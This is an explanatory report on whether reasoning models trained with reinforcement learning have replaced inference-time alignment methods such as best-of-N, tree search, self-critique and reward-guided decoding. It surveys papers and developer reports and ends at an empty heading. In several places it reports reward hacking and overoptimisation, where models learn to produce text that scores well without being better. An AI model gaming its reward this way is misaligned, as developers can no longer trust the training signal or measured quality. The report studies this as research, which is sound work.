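# Did reasoning models' test-time compute subsume academic inference-time alignment?

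## Inference-time alignment, reasoning models, and what "subsumed" could mean

Inference-time alignment steers a language model towards stated preferences or rules while it generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Researchers developed most methods for doing this between about 2020 and 2024. Some methods sample many answers and keep the best one, some prompt a model to criticise and rewrite its own draft, and some use a second model to favour certain words as the first generates text. All of them use test-time compute, which is computation done after training to answer a query.

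OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both companies had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make a model write a long chain of thought before its answer. In that chain of thought, these reasoning models check their work, drop approaches that fail and start again. Older inference-time procedures made ordinary models do much the same from outside. Whether training has subsumed inference-time alignment depends a good deal on what "subsumed" means.

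### How a language model writes, and how training changes it

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A decoding rule picks one, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Several of the methods below depend on this variation.

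Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. It continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by a jumble about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

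Much of that further training uses human preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on example answers so that it follows instructions. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use those choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser. Its reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons, and the difference between two scores represented how likely a human labeller was to prefer one answer to the other. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to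 make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the model near its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same job without a separate reward model. It adjusts the weights directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With either method, the developer trains the model once, and every later answer comes from the changed model.

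### Three families of methods that leave the weights alone

The simplest way to use a reward model without further training the language model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues tried this with N set to 64. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the team used the same reward model for reinforcement learning instead, people preferred the result to the original model only 58% of the time. Best-of-64 did better by this measure, but it had to generate 64 answers for each one it delivered.

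Best-of-N also has a known weakness, which researchers call overoptimisation. A reward model only approximates what people want, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a test on grade-school maths problems in which the selected answers' reward scores kept rising as N grew, while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

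Other search methods prune before the answer is complete. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each by a token, and drops the weakest at every step. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, spends more evaluations on the promising branches, and passes the results back up the tree before choosing the next token. In an example from *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), the task was to finish the sentence "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." on a positive note. A PPO-trained model rated "bad" as the most likely next word, which doesn't lead to a positive ending. Search scored continuations a few tokens ahead and chose "person". Across many such prompts, search raised the rate of positive endings by 34 percentage points over plain sampling from the same model, while best-of-50 barely helped. *Tree of Thoughts*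 (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied search to whole reasoning steps in puzzles such as the Game of 24, with the model rating its own partial solutions and backtracking from poor ones.

Prompted self-critique needs no reward model. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, critique it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the draft reply is a bland remark about socialising and staying active. The model's feedback is that the reply contains nothing about the game and shows little understanding of what the user wants. The rewrite mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination and asks whether the user has played before. On dialogue, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. On maths, its score barely improved, from 92.9 to 93.1, because the model could not find its own errors.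 ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source could tell the model that an answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5%.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of loop for safety. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first draft recommends an app. After one prompt to point out what is harmful in the reply and another to rewrite it, the model advises against the hacking as an invasion of privacy. Anthropic collected the revised answers and trained the model on them, so that later models would give the better answer straight away, without running the loop for each user. This moved one inference-time procedure into training nearly two years before o1.

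Reward-guided decoding uses a reward model to help choose tokens during generation. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added using a reward model, and chooses the token with the highest weighted sum of probability and reward. In one example, a user wants help with a light show. Greedy decoding repeated a question about how many strings of lights there were, while ARGS produced a plan covering types of lights, power strips and a test run. Average reward rose by 19.56%, but this figure is somewhat suspect because the same reward model both guided the decoding and scored the results. A separate comparison judged by GPT-4, in which ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time, is better evidence.

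A reward model trained on finished answers may not score partial ones reliably. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore train a "prefix scorer" to predict the finished text's reward from a partial text. In their example, the prompt is "Will this paper get accepted?" and the goal is positive sentiment, so the scorer lowers the probability of likely tokens that are leading to a negative reply. They also applied the scorer to short blocks of text instead of single tokens, and matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples.

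These families overlap. The tree search of Liu and colleagues uses a learned scorer to pick tokens, so it could also count as reward-guided decoding, and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) classes ARGS as tree search, alongside Tree of Thoughts. "Academic" is also a loose term, since WebGPT came from OpenAI, Constitutional AI came from Anthropic, and most of the controlled decoding team worked at Google DeepMind. Their inventors published all these methods as research, with enough detail for others to copy.

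### Why researchers wanted them

The most obvious reason to align models at inference time was to avoid the expense of training. Khanov and colleagues, who worked at a university, complained that PPO training is unstable and expensive, and that developers have to repeat it whenever the reward model changes. If the reward model is used only during generation, developers can replace it the same day.

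The second attraction is that the objective stays adjustable. Mudgal and colleagues contrast methods that improve the generator, which take little compute to run but leave little to configure afterwards, with "inference-time add-on" methods. They combined scorers for several rewards at generation time without additional training. ARGS has an adjustable weight, and setting it to zero gives ordinary decoding.

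Finally, many researchers and users cannot retrain the model they care about. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes these methods as useful when weights are frozen or inaccessible, and a survey by Wu (2025), *Sailing by the Stars*, recommends them where fine-tuning is infeasible or too expensive. Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer even worked on a base model that was not used to train it. These motives have persisted since the first reasoning models appeared. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still presents the approach as a "lightweight alternative" to training.

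These methods are only partly "lightweight," however. Someone still has to train the reward model or the prefix scorer, and the methods save on training by doing more computation for every query. ARGS, for example, runs its reward model on each candidate at each token. Methods that only select among candidates are also limited, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* points out, because they can do no better than the best candidate the base policy (the model they start from) generates.

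### What a reasoning model is

Reinforcement learning can raise that ceiling because it changes what the model writes. For reasoning models, the reward usually comes from checking the answer, not from a model of human preferences. In Lambert's example, the question is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model can write anything before its final number, which a short program extracts. The reward is 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Training repeatedly samples several answers to each question and adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely.

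In this cycle, a model can learn to think for longer without being told to. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between tags before the answer. During training, its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, probably because attempts that included some checking were correct more often, so training made checking more likely. In one sample, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "wait" and re-examines the problem from the start. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training.

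This behavior carries over to questions with no checkable answer. When Lambert asked for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 wrote one directly, while R1 first worked through possible imagery, a theme and a rhyme scheme. Such text is made up of reasoning tokens, which require computation like any other output, even when the user never sees them. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o1's reasoning.

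According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learns to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. Yao and colleagues had described Tree of Thoughts in nearly the same terms, which helps explain why people connect reasoning models with the older work. But in Tree of Thoughts a separate program kept the list of branches and decided which to extend, whereas a reasoning model does all of this in one stream of text, without an outside scorer.

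### Four claims inside one word

The claim that reasoning models "subsumed" inference-time alignment could first be about *function*, meaning that the chain of thought now does what the outer procedure did. This would be true if the model actually compares candidates, as best-of-N does, or finds and fixes faults in a draft, as Self-Refine tries to. Text that sounds like checking is not enough, because a model can write "wait" many times and never change its answer.

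It could also be a claim about *performance*, that an outer procedure adds little once the underlying model is a reasoning model. This idea predates reasoning models. Liu and colleagues open their 2023 paper by remarking that tree search "may seem unnecessary" after PPO training, then report that it helped more than a longer run of PPO.

Saying that reasoning models subsumed the goals of inference-time alignment is a stronger claim. Inference-time alignment aimed to make text helpful, harmless, positive in tone, or faithful to whatever preference a user chose at the time, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable answers aims to make answers correct. A model could become much better at mathematics without getting better at respecting preferences, unless its reasoning also serves those aims or further training adds them. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason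 about written safety rules, is an example of such training.

The remaining sense of "subsumed" concerns *use*. It is a matter of historical fact whether developers and their customers have replaced the older methods with reasoning models.

R1-Zero supports the function claim fairly well but counts against the performance claim. Its developers describe verification, reflection and alternative approaches all appearing within a single response. But when DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem and took the most common one, accuracy on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, which removed about two fifths of the remaining errors. Majority voting is a crude outer procedure that uses no reward model and works only where answers can match exactly, but o1 also improved with a method much closer to best-of-N. OpenAI reports 74% on AIME with one sample per problem and 93% when a learned scoring function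 picked from 1,000.

R1-Zero did not meet the alignment goals either. It was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To turn the approach into a product, DeepSeek returned to an older method for R1, trained reward models. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

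Evidence on how widely these methods are used is mixed. Lambert finds that, as of 2026, openly documented recipes for reasoning models do not commonly use a trained scorer to pick among parallel answers. He also notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use relatives of best-of-N, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call the method widely used in practice. Low use would not prove that the older methods had stopped helping, because a company might decide that 1,000 samples per question cost too much even when they raise a model's score from 74% to 93%.

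## Theory: decoding and training can aim at the same distribution

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and best-of-N does not, but both can be attempts to solve the same optimisation problem. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF, DPO, controlled decoding and best-of-N as different approximations to that problem's solution. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a trained model could replace a decoding procedure, but its strength depends on how closely each method approximates the solution and which reward the problem uses.

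### The problem and its solution

Take a single prompt. The base policy p gives every possible answer y a probability p(y), and a reward function gives it a score r(y). The developer wants a new policy q that earns a high average reward without drifting far from p, and so looks for the q that maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q means the average over answers drawn from q. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over those same answers. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. β sets how strongly q is penalized for moving away from p. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify this penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

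The solution, which I will call the target, is

t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best policy is the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a short proof. Substituting the formula for t into the definition of KL divergence gives

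KL(q ‖ t) = KL(q ‖ p) − E_q[r(y)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ t)

The first term on the right is the same for every q, so raising J requires bringing q closer to t. J is highest when q equals t.

Suppose a user asks, "Is my cover letter good?", and the model can give only three answers. The table shows the base policy, two versions of the target, and best-of-4 for comparison.

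| Answer | Reward | Base policy | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, it's great." | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| B: "No, it needs work." | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | 53% |
| C: "Yes, but cut the second paragraph." | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | 34% |

For β = 1, the three base probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then divided by their new total of 2.15. The target has an objective value J of 0.77, against 0.50 for the base policy. Always giving answer C would earn the highest reward, but its J is −0.30 because it moves too far from the base policy, which gives C only a tenth of the time. Halving β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the target then puts most of its probability on C.

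### Getting there by changing weights

Nobody can compute the target directly for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. PPO avoids computing Z by sampling. The model writes an answer, and the algorithm scores it as r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) and updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by eliminating Z. They take logarithms of the formula for the target and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(t(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Under the usual model of human preferences, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and DPO trains on preference pairs with β log(q(y)/p(y)) in place of the reward.

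Neither method is guaranteed to reach t. A network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent t exactly. In that case, as Dymetman points out, maximising J gives the policy with the lowest KL(q ‖ t) that the network can represent. This assumes that the optimiser finds the maximum.

### Getting there by selecting samples

Rejection sampling is a decoding method that samples exactly from the target distribution. It draws an answer from the base policy and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. In the cover-letter example with β = 1, it accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always, and the accepted answers follow the target column of the table. This takes an average of 3.4 draws per accepted answer, or 6.6 with β = 0.5.

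Real text can require far more computation. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse rejection sampling at every step of generation. Their bound on the number of draws grows exponentially as β shrinks, and they call strong alignment done this way computationally infeasible. Their own method is faster but allows a small error. On a diffusion language model, it matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries to the model.

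Soft best-of-N samples a fixed number N of answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/β). The distribution of its output approaches the target distribution as N grows. Ordinary best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring answer, so it has no β, and N alone determines how far it moves from the base policy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities of best-of-n's outputs. Best-of-4 returns answer A only when all four samples are A, which happens 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. It returns A or B when none of the four is C, which happens 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so B alone gets 53% and C gets 34%. These probabilities differ from the target's for any β, but the average rewards are close. At a KL divergence of 0.52, best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.21, compared with 1.26 for the target.

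Researchers long used the formula log N − (N−1)/N for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For N = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), while the true divergence in the cover-letter example is 1.62. The divergence in that example can never exceed 2.30, however large N becomes, because best-of-N can at most return C every time. The bound is close to exact when the N samples are almost never duplicates, as is normal for long answers.

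The bound also implies that moving far by selection alone takes many samples. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats, so a divergence of 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because policies beyond that point showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Much of the useful range therefore still requires more samples than are ordinarily drawn.

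Best-of-N converges on the target in some idealised settings. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved this for a model that generates each token independently of the others, with a reward summed over tokens. In real language models, each token depends on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring positions. This still excludes a reward for whether a whole argument is coherent.

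Both proofs also let N grow exponentially with the length of the answer. A shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which again requires roughly 60,000 samples. In Balasundaram and Rameshwar's result, the divergence per token shrinks to zero, but the total divergence over a long answer need not. For a single draw, they show that the two distributions match exactly only if the rewards of base-policy answers follow one particular exponential curve, which a model with a finite vocabulary cannot produce.

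### Steering one token at a time

Reward-guided decoding avoids generating thousands of full answers by reweighting each token as the model writes. For the finished answers to follow the target, the method needs to know how promising each partial text is. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, set out the exact rule. Writing s for the text so far and v for a possible next token, it is

V(s) = β log E_p[exp(r(y)/β) | s]

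t(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) exp(V(s, v)/β)

V, called the soft value, is calculated from the average of exp(reward/β) over many completions sampled from the base policy, which gives extra weight to the best endings. In the cover-letter example, two answers begin with "Yes" and one with "No". With β = 1, the soft value of "Yes" is 0.65 and that of "No" is 1. Applying the rule lowers the probability of "Yes" from 70% to 62%, which equals the combined probability of A and C in the target.

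Khanov and colleagues' ARGS uses an ordinary reward model in place of V. Its score for each candidate token is

score(v) = LM(v | s) + w · r(s, v)

where LM is the language model's own score for the token and w is the adjustable weight. ARGS either keeps the token with the highest score or samples one with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score.

If LM is a log-probability, the sampling version has the same form as the exact rule but uses r(s, v) in place of the soft value. The reward model was trained on comparisons of complete answers, so its score for "Yes" need not reflect how the sentence might end.

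Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give partial texts any scores. Training fixes only the total for a finished answer, and infinitely many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well. In their extreme case, the whole reward falls on the last token and every earlier prefix scores zero. ARGS would then generate exactly as the base policy does until the final token, so "Yes" would stay at 70% in the cover-letter example.

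This proof shows only what can happen. ARGS did raise rewards in practice, so its reward model must have learned something useful about prefixes. But Khanov and colleagues also found that average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. They suspected that a heavy weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole text, as one would expect if the prefix scores were poor.

An obvious fix is to train the reward model on prefixes. The 2024 paper does this by cutting both answers in a preference pair to the same length and assuming that the better answer also has the better opening. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the best answer beats the second-best, and the second-best beats two poor answers that open the same way as the best one. The best answer's opening has then won one comparison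 and lost two, so the reward model learns to score it below the second-best answer's opening.

The prefix scorer in Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding estimates the average final reward if the base policy finishes the text. One version samples completions from the base policy and trains the scorer to predict each one's final reward from every prefix. Another uses the fact that a prefix's value must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, so it can learn from stored answers. During generation, the method multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the scorer's estimate for the text with that token added and λ corresponds to 1/β.

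This handles prefixes properly, but an ordinary average is still not the soft value. The average for "Yes" is only 0.29, because most answers that begin that way are empty praise. With λ = 1, controlled decoding gives A, B and C probabilities of 24%, 47% and 29%, while the target probabilities are 28%, 38% and 34%. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective differs from the one behind RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues prove that guiding by the ordinary average does not in general solve the original problem. Zhou and colleagues' method instead learns the whole distribution of final rewards from each prefix and can use it to calculate the soft value for any β.

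Rashid and colleagues (2025) give a starker example. One prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled decoding values them at 0 and 4, so it chooses the second and misses the best answer. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix's value should not depend on the base policy, and propose scoring each prefix by its best possible ending. I think this overcorrects, at least if the goal is the KL-regularised target. The risky prefix has a soft value of 5.3 when β = 1 but only 1.7 when β = 10, so the safe prefix is better when the penalty for drifting from the base policy is large. The soft value approaches the plain average as β grows and the reward of the best ending as β approaches zero.

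Controlled decoding can also work in blocks, by sampling K short continuations, keeping the one with the highest value, and repeating. The divergence bound then applies to each block separately. Choosing among 16 candidates for each of ten blocks allows a divergence of up to 18.4 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16, while generating about the same number of tokens. This helps explain how the blockwise method could match best-of-N with far fewer samples.

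Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build token scores into the reward model itself. Their reward model is a second language model, π_r, and an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that π_r gives its tokens:

r(y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Training uses the usual preference pairs and pushes the sum higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. In a model trained for harmlessness, words such as "respect" and "kind" received high token rewards, and "ignore" and "cruel" received low ones. GenARM generates text by multiplying the base policy's probability for each token by π_r's probability raised to the power 1/β. This takes one pass through each model per token, whereas ARGS scores every candidate token separately.

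Xu and colleagues prove that this form can match any reward function, in the sense that some π_r leads to the same target over complete answers. GenARM gives every token a meaningful score, but its sampling rule only approximates the target, because it rescales the probabilities at every token, while the target rescales them once over whole answers. In the cover-letter example with β = 1, GenARM says "No" 12% of the time even if π_r reproduces the rewards perfectly, when the target is 38%.

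### What a shared target leaves open

Given the same base policy, reward and β, training and decoding have the same ideal output distribution, so they can be compared by how close each comes to it. Decoding can take much more compute per query, since rejection sampling may need thousands of samples where a trained model needs one.

The formula also doesn't correct for errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates an answer by one point, the target with β = 0.5 gives that answer e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight it should have relative to the others. Aminian and colleagues show that the quality of best-of-N depends on the reward model's errors and on how much probability the base policy gives to good answers. They find that soft best-of-N can reduce the harm from a poor reward model, because it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring answer. This report discusses measured overoptimisation alongside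 the experiments on human preferences.

Even when decoding and training share a target, decoding can still change the distribution after training. Suppose training has reached the target with β = 1, and a decoding method then applies the same reward again, using the trained model as its base policy. The two multiplications combine to give the target with β = 0.5, which raises answer C from 34% to 66% in the example. Whether that is an improvement depends on how far one trusts the reward. If the decoder uses a different reward, the result reflects both rewards.

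These results also don't establish what happens within a chain of thought. For a reasoning model, y is the whole output, including the chain of thought. Ideal training would make each complete output more or less likely according to its reward. This determines which outputs should become common, but not whether the text inside them compares candidates or repairs a draft. A model that writes three attempts and settles on one has not drawn three independent samples from the base policy and scored them. Experiments are needed to determine whether its deliberation has a similar effect.

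### Right answers are a different reward

For mathematics and code, the usual training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and hard for the model to manipulate, because an exact checker computes them. With this reward, the target multiplies the base policy's probability of every correct output by exp(1/β) and leaves the probabilities of incorrect outputs unchanged, before rescaling them all to sum to 1. As β approaches zero, the target becomes what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base policy restricted to correct outputs.

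Decoding can also reach the filtered model, by sampling until the checker accepts. If the base policy is right one time in six, this takes six samples on average. But the checker needs something to check against, such as the reference answers a developer has for the training questions. A user with a new maths problem usually has none. What a model learns in training can carry over to questions without a known answer, while a decoder has to fall back on majority voting or a learned scorer. The two methods are therefore no longer exactly equivalent on the questions people want answered, except in cases such as code that comes with tests.

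In practice, training may not reach the filtered model either. Some recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, which leaves the problem without a unique solution. A model that always repeats one correct output then earns the same perfect score as a model that keeps all the variety of the base policy. Dymetman argues that even with a penalty, a small β can push a network that cannot represent the filtered model towards a few safe outputs. In his toy example with five possible outputs, a policy that is 98% correct but badly skewed scores better on the objective at small β than one that is 93% correct and close to the filtered model. He connects this to reports that reasoning training raises accuracy on a single attempt but sometimes leaves the model worse than its base policy when both get many attempts.

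Rewarding only correctness also doesn't teach a model which correct solutions people prefer. Suppose the base policy solves a problem clearly 20% of the time, solves it in a mix of two languages 20% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Rewarding correctness raises the first two probabilities equally for any value of β, so the mixed-language solution stays as common as the clear one. The mixture of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's reasoning is consistent with this. A reward model trained on human preferences would score the clear solution higher.

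The equivalence therefore holds when training and decoding use the *same* reward. Reinforcement learning on correct answers has the same target as selecting correct answers, and RLHF has the same target as best-of-N under a preference reward model. The equivalence does not imply that training for correctness can replace decoding with a preference reward. If reasoning models do meet the older methods' aims, it must be because their reasoning happens to serve human preferences as well, or because developers trained for those preferences separately, as DeepSeek did when it turned R1-Zero's approach into R1.

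## Developers' reports: what was dropped and what the trained models did instead

When training and decoding aim at the same distribution, a developer can choose between them on practical grounds. DeepSeek tried step-by-step scoring and tree search while building R1 and abandoned both. Moonshot AI left tree search out of its Kimi k1.5 model and argued that a long chain of thought can replace it. OpenAI built an elaborate selection pipeline around o1 for a programming contest, then beat that pipeline's result with a later model and a much simpler selection rule. All three companies explain their choices, but none published an experiment that separates the effect of training from everything else that changed.

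### Two methods DeepSeek gave up

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished answer. If a solution has an arithmetic error on line three, the process reward model should give that line a low score. A search can then drop the solution at that point, or a training algorithm can discourage the step.

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* explains why scoring individual reasoning steps did not work well in training. Steps are easy to define for a column of equations but hard to define for reasoning in general. Judging whether each step is right is also difficult, because models may do it badly and people cannot do it at the scale training requires. DeepSeek also found that a learned step scorer leads to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write text that scores well without being any better. Retraining the scorer to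 fix this takes more compute and complicates the process.

DeepSeek was wary of learned reward models in general. For reasoning tasks, it used only rules that checked the answer. When it later trained R1 on human preferences, it used learned reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

In the same appendix, DeepSeek concedes that process reward models are good at reranking a model's top N answers and assisting a guided search. It objected that these benefits were small compared with the extra computation they required during large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek therefore rejected them as a training signal, but its objection largely doesn't apply to using them to score a finished model's answers.

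DeepSeek modelled its tree search on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. It prompted the language model to tag its reasoning steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps. A value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, guided the search. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle, hoping better models would produce better searches.

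AlphaGo improved in this way, but DeepSeek's models did not keep improving. A chess position allows a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster. DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each node, which sometimes left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model that guided the search was also hard to train, which limited how good the search could be. DeepSeek also concedes in the appendix that tree search with an already trained value model can improve answers at inference time. It adds that its failures don't prove either method incapable of producing a good reasoning model.

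### What R1 did instead, and what voting still added

*DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning as a way to improve "in-context search", meaning search within the chain of thought. With no outside program setting its token budget, R1 wrote fewer than 100 tokens for a question like "1+1=?", fewer than 7,000 for simple competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest ones.

DeepSeek compared R1 with majority voting among answers from an ordinary model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a collection of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 answer, but voting among them barely raised the solve rate. DeepSeek attributes this to the fact that independent samples cannot build on one another. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts,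 voting will select that mistake, whereas a model that can backtrack may fix it.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because GPT-4o comes from another company and scored only 9.3% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's own V3, an ordinary model with the same pretrained base as R1, scored 39.2%, so majority voting with V3 would have been a much better test. Majority voting is also the weakest of the outer procedures on hard problems. It works only when the right answer is the most common one, whereas best-of-N with a good scorer can pick a right answer that appears once in sixteen attempts.

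Voting did help R1 itself, raising its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% with one answer to 86.7%. At least one of 64 answers was right on 90.0% of problems, so voting achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with a perfect selector. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's reasoning sometimes gets stuck on a wrong path, and says that voting or tree search can complement it.

The gains were larger for the smaller open models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs to reason in the same style. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% with one answer and 83.3% with a vote among 64, which is higher than R1's score with a single answer. The 32-billion-parameter version gained less, going from 72.6% to 83.3%. Sampling many attempts still helped both models, even though they had learned from R1's examples of checking and backtracking.

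### Kimi k1.5 and the flattened search tree

*Kimi k1.5* (Moonshot AI, 2025) gives a more theoretical reason for leaving out search. A method like Tree of Thoughts records the partial solutions it has tried and a critic's assessment of each, and uses that record to choose what to try next. Both the solutions and the assessments can be text, so a model can write the whole search as one passage. For example, it can try factoring an equation, notice that this fails, go back, and complete the square. If the model learns to continue such passages well, it can carry out the search without a separate program. The number of tokens then serves as the search budget, and a longer context allows more search steps.

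This view also led the Kimi Team to drop the value function, which in standard reinforcement learning estimates the chance of success after each step. A perfect value function would give a mistaken step a lower value than a correct one, so training would discourage it. But a model that makes a mistake, notices it and recovers has practised something useful. The team therefore rewarded only the final answer, so a solution that recovered from a mistake could receive the same reward as a direct one.

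Kimi k1.5 used no Monte Carlo tree search, value functions or process reward models, and scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 74.4% that OpenAI reported for o1 with one answer per problem. The team did not test whether adding any of these techniques would have raised the score. The team also reports that accuracy rose with output length, but both rose during training, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having room for more search steps.

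Before reinforcement learning began, the team used prompts to build a small set of worked solutions that showed planning, evaluation of intermediate steps, reflection and exploration of alternatives, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model had therefore already learned some search behaviour from examples produced by something close to prompted self-critique. R1-Zero had no such fine-tuning stage, so it is better evidence that these behaviours can emerge from rewards for correct answers.

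Kimi's training also retained selection. To teach a model to give shorter answers, the team sampled eight answers to each question, kept the shortest correct one and fine-tuned on it. This is best-of-8 with brevity as the score, but the developer did it once, during training, instead of repeating it for every user.

A later DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), tests whether one long attempt can replace several parallel ones. It uses BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions on which a model can run out of context before it finishes. The model scored 51.4 under the ordinary limit. The score rose to 67.6 when a simple program cleared the history of past searches each time the context was nearly full and let the model continue. Running several independent attempts and keeping the one with the fewest steps gave a comparable score but took many more steps in total. This favours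 serial reasoning, although choosing by fewest steps is crude and a trained scorer might have done better. The long attempt also depended on an outside program to manage its context.

### o1's three scores on one exam

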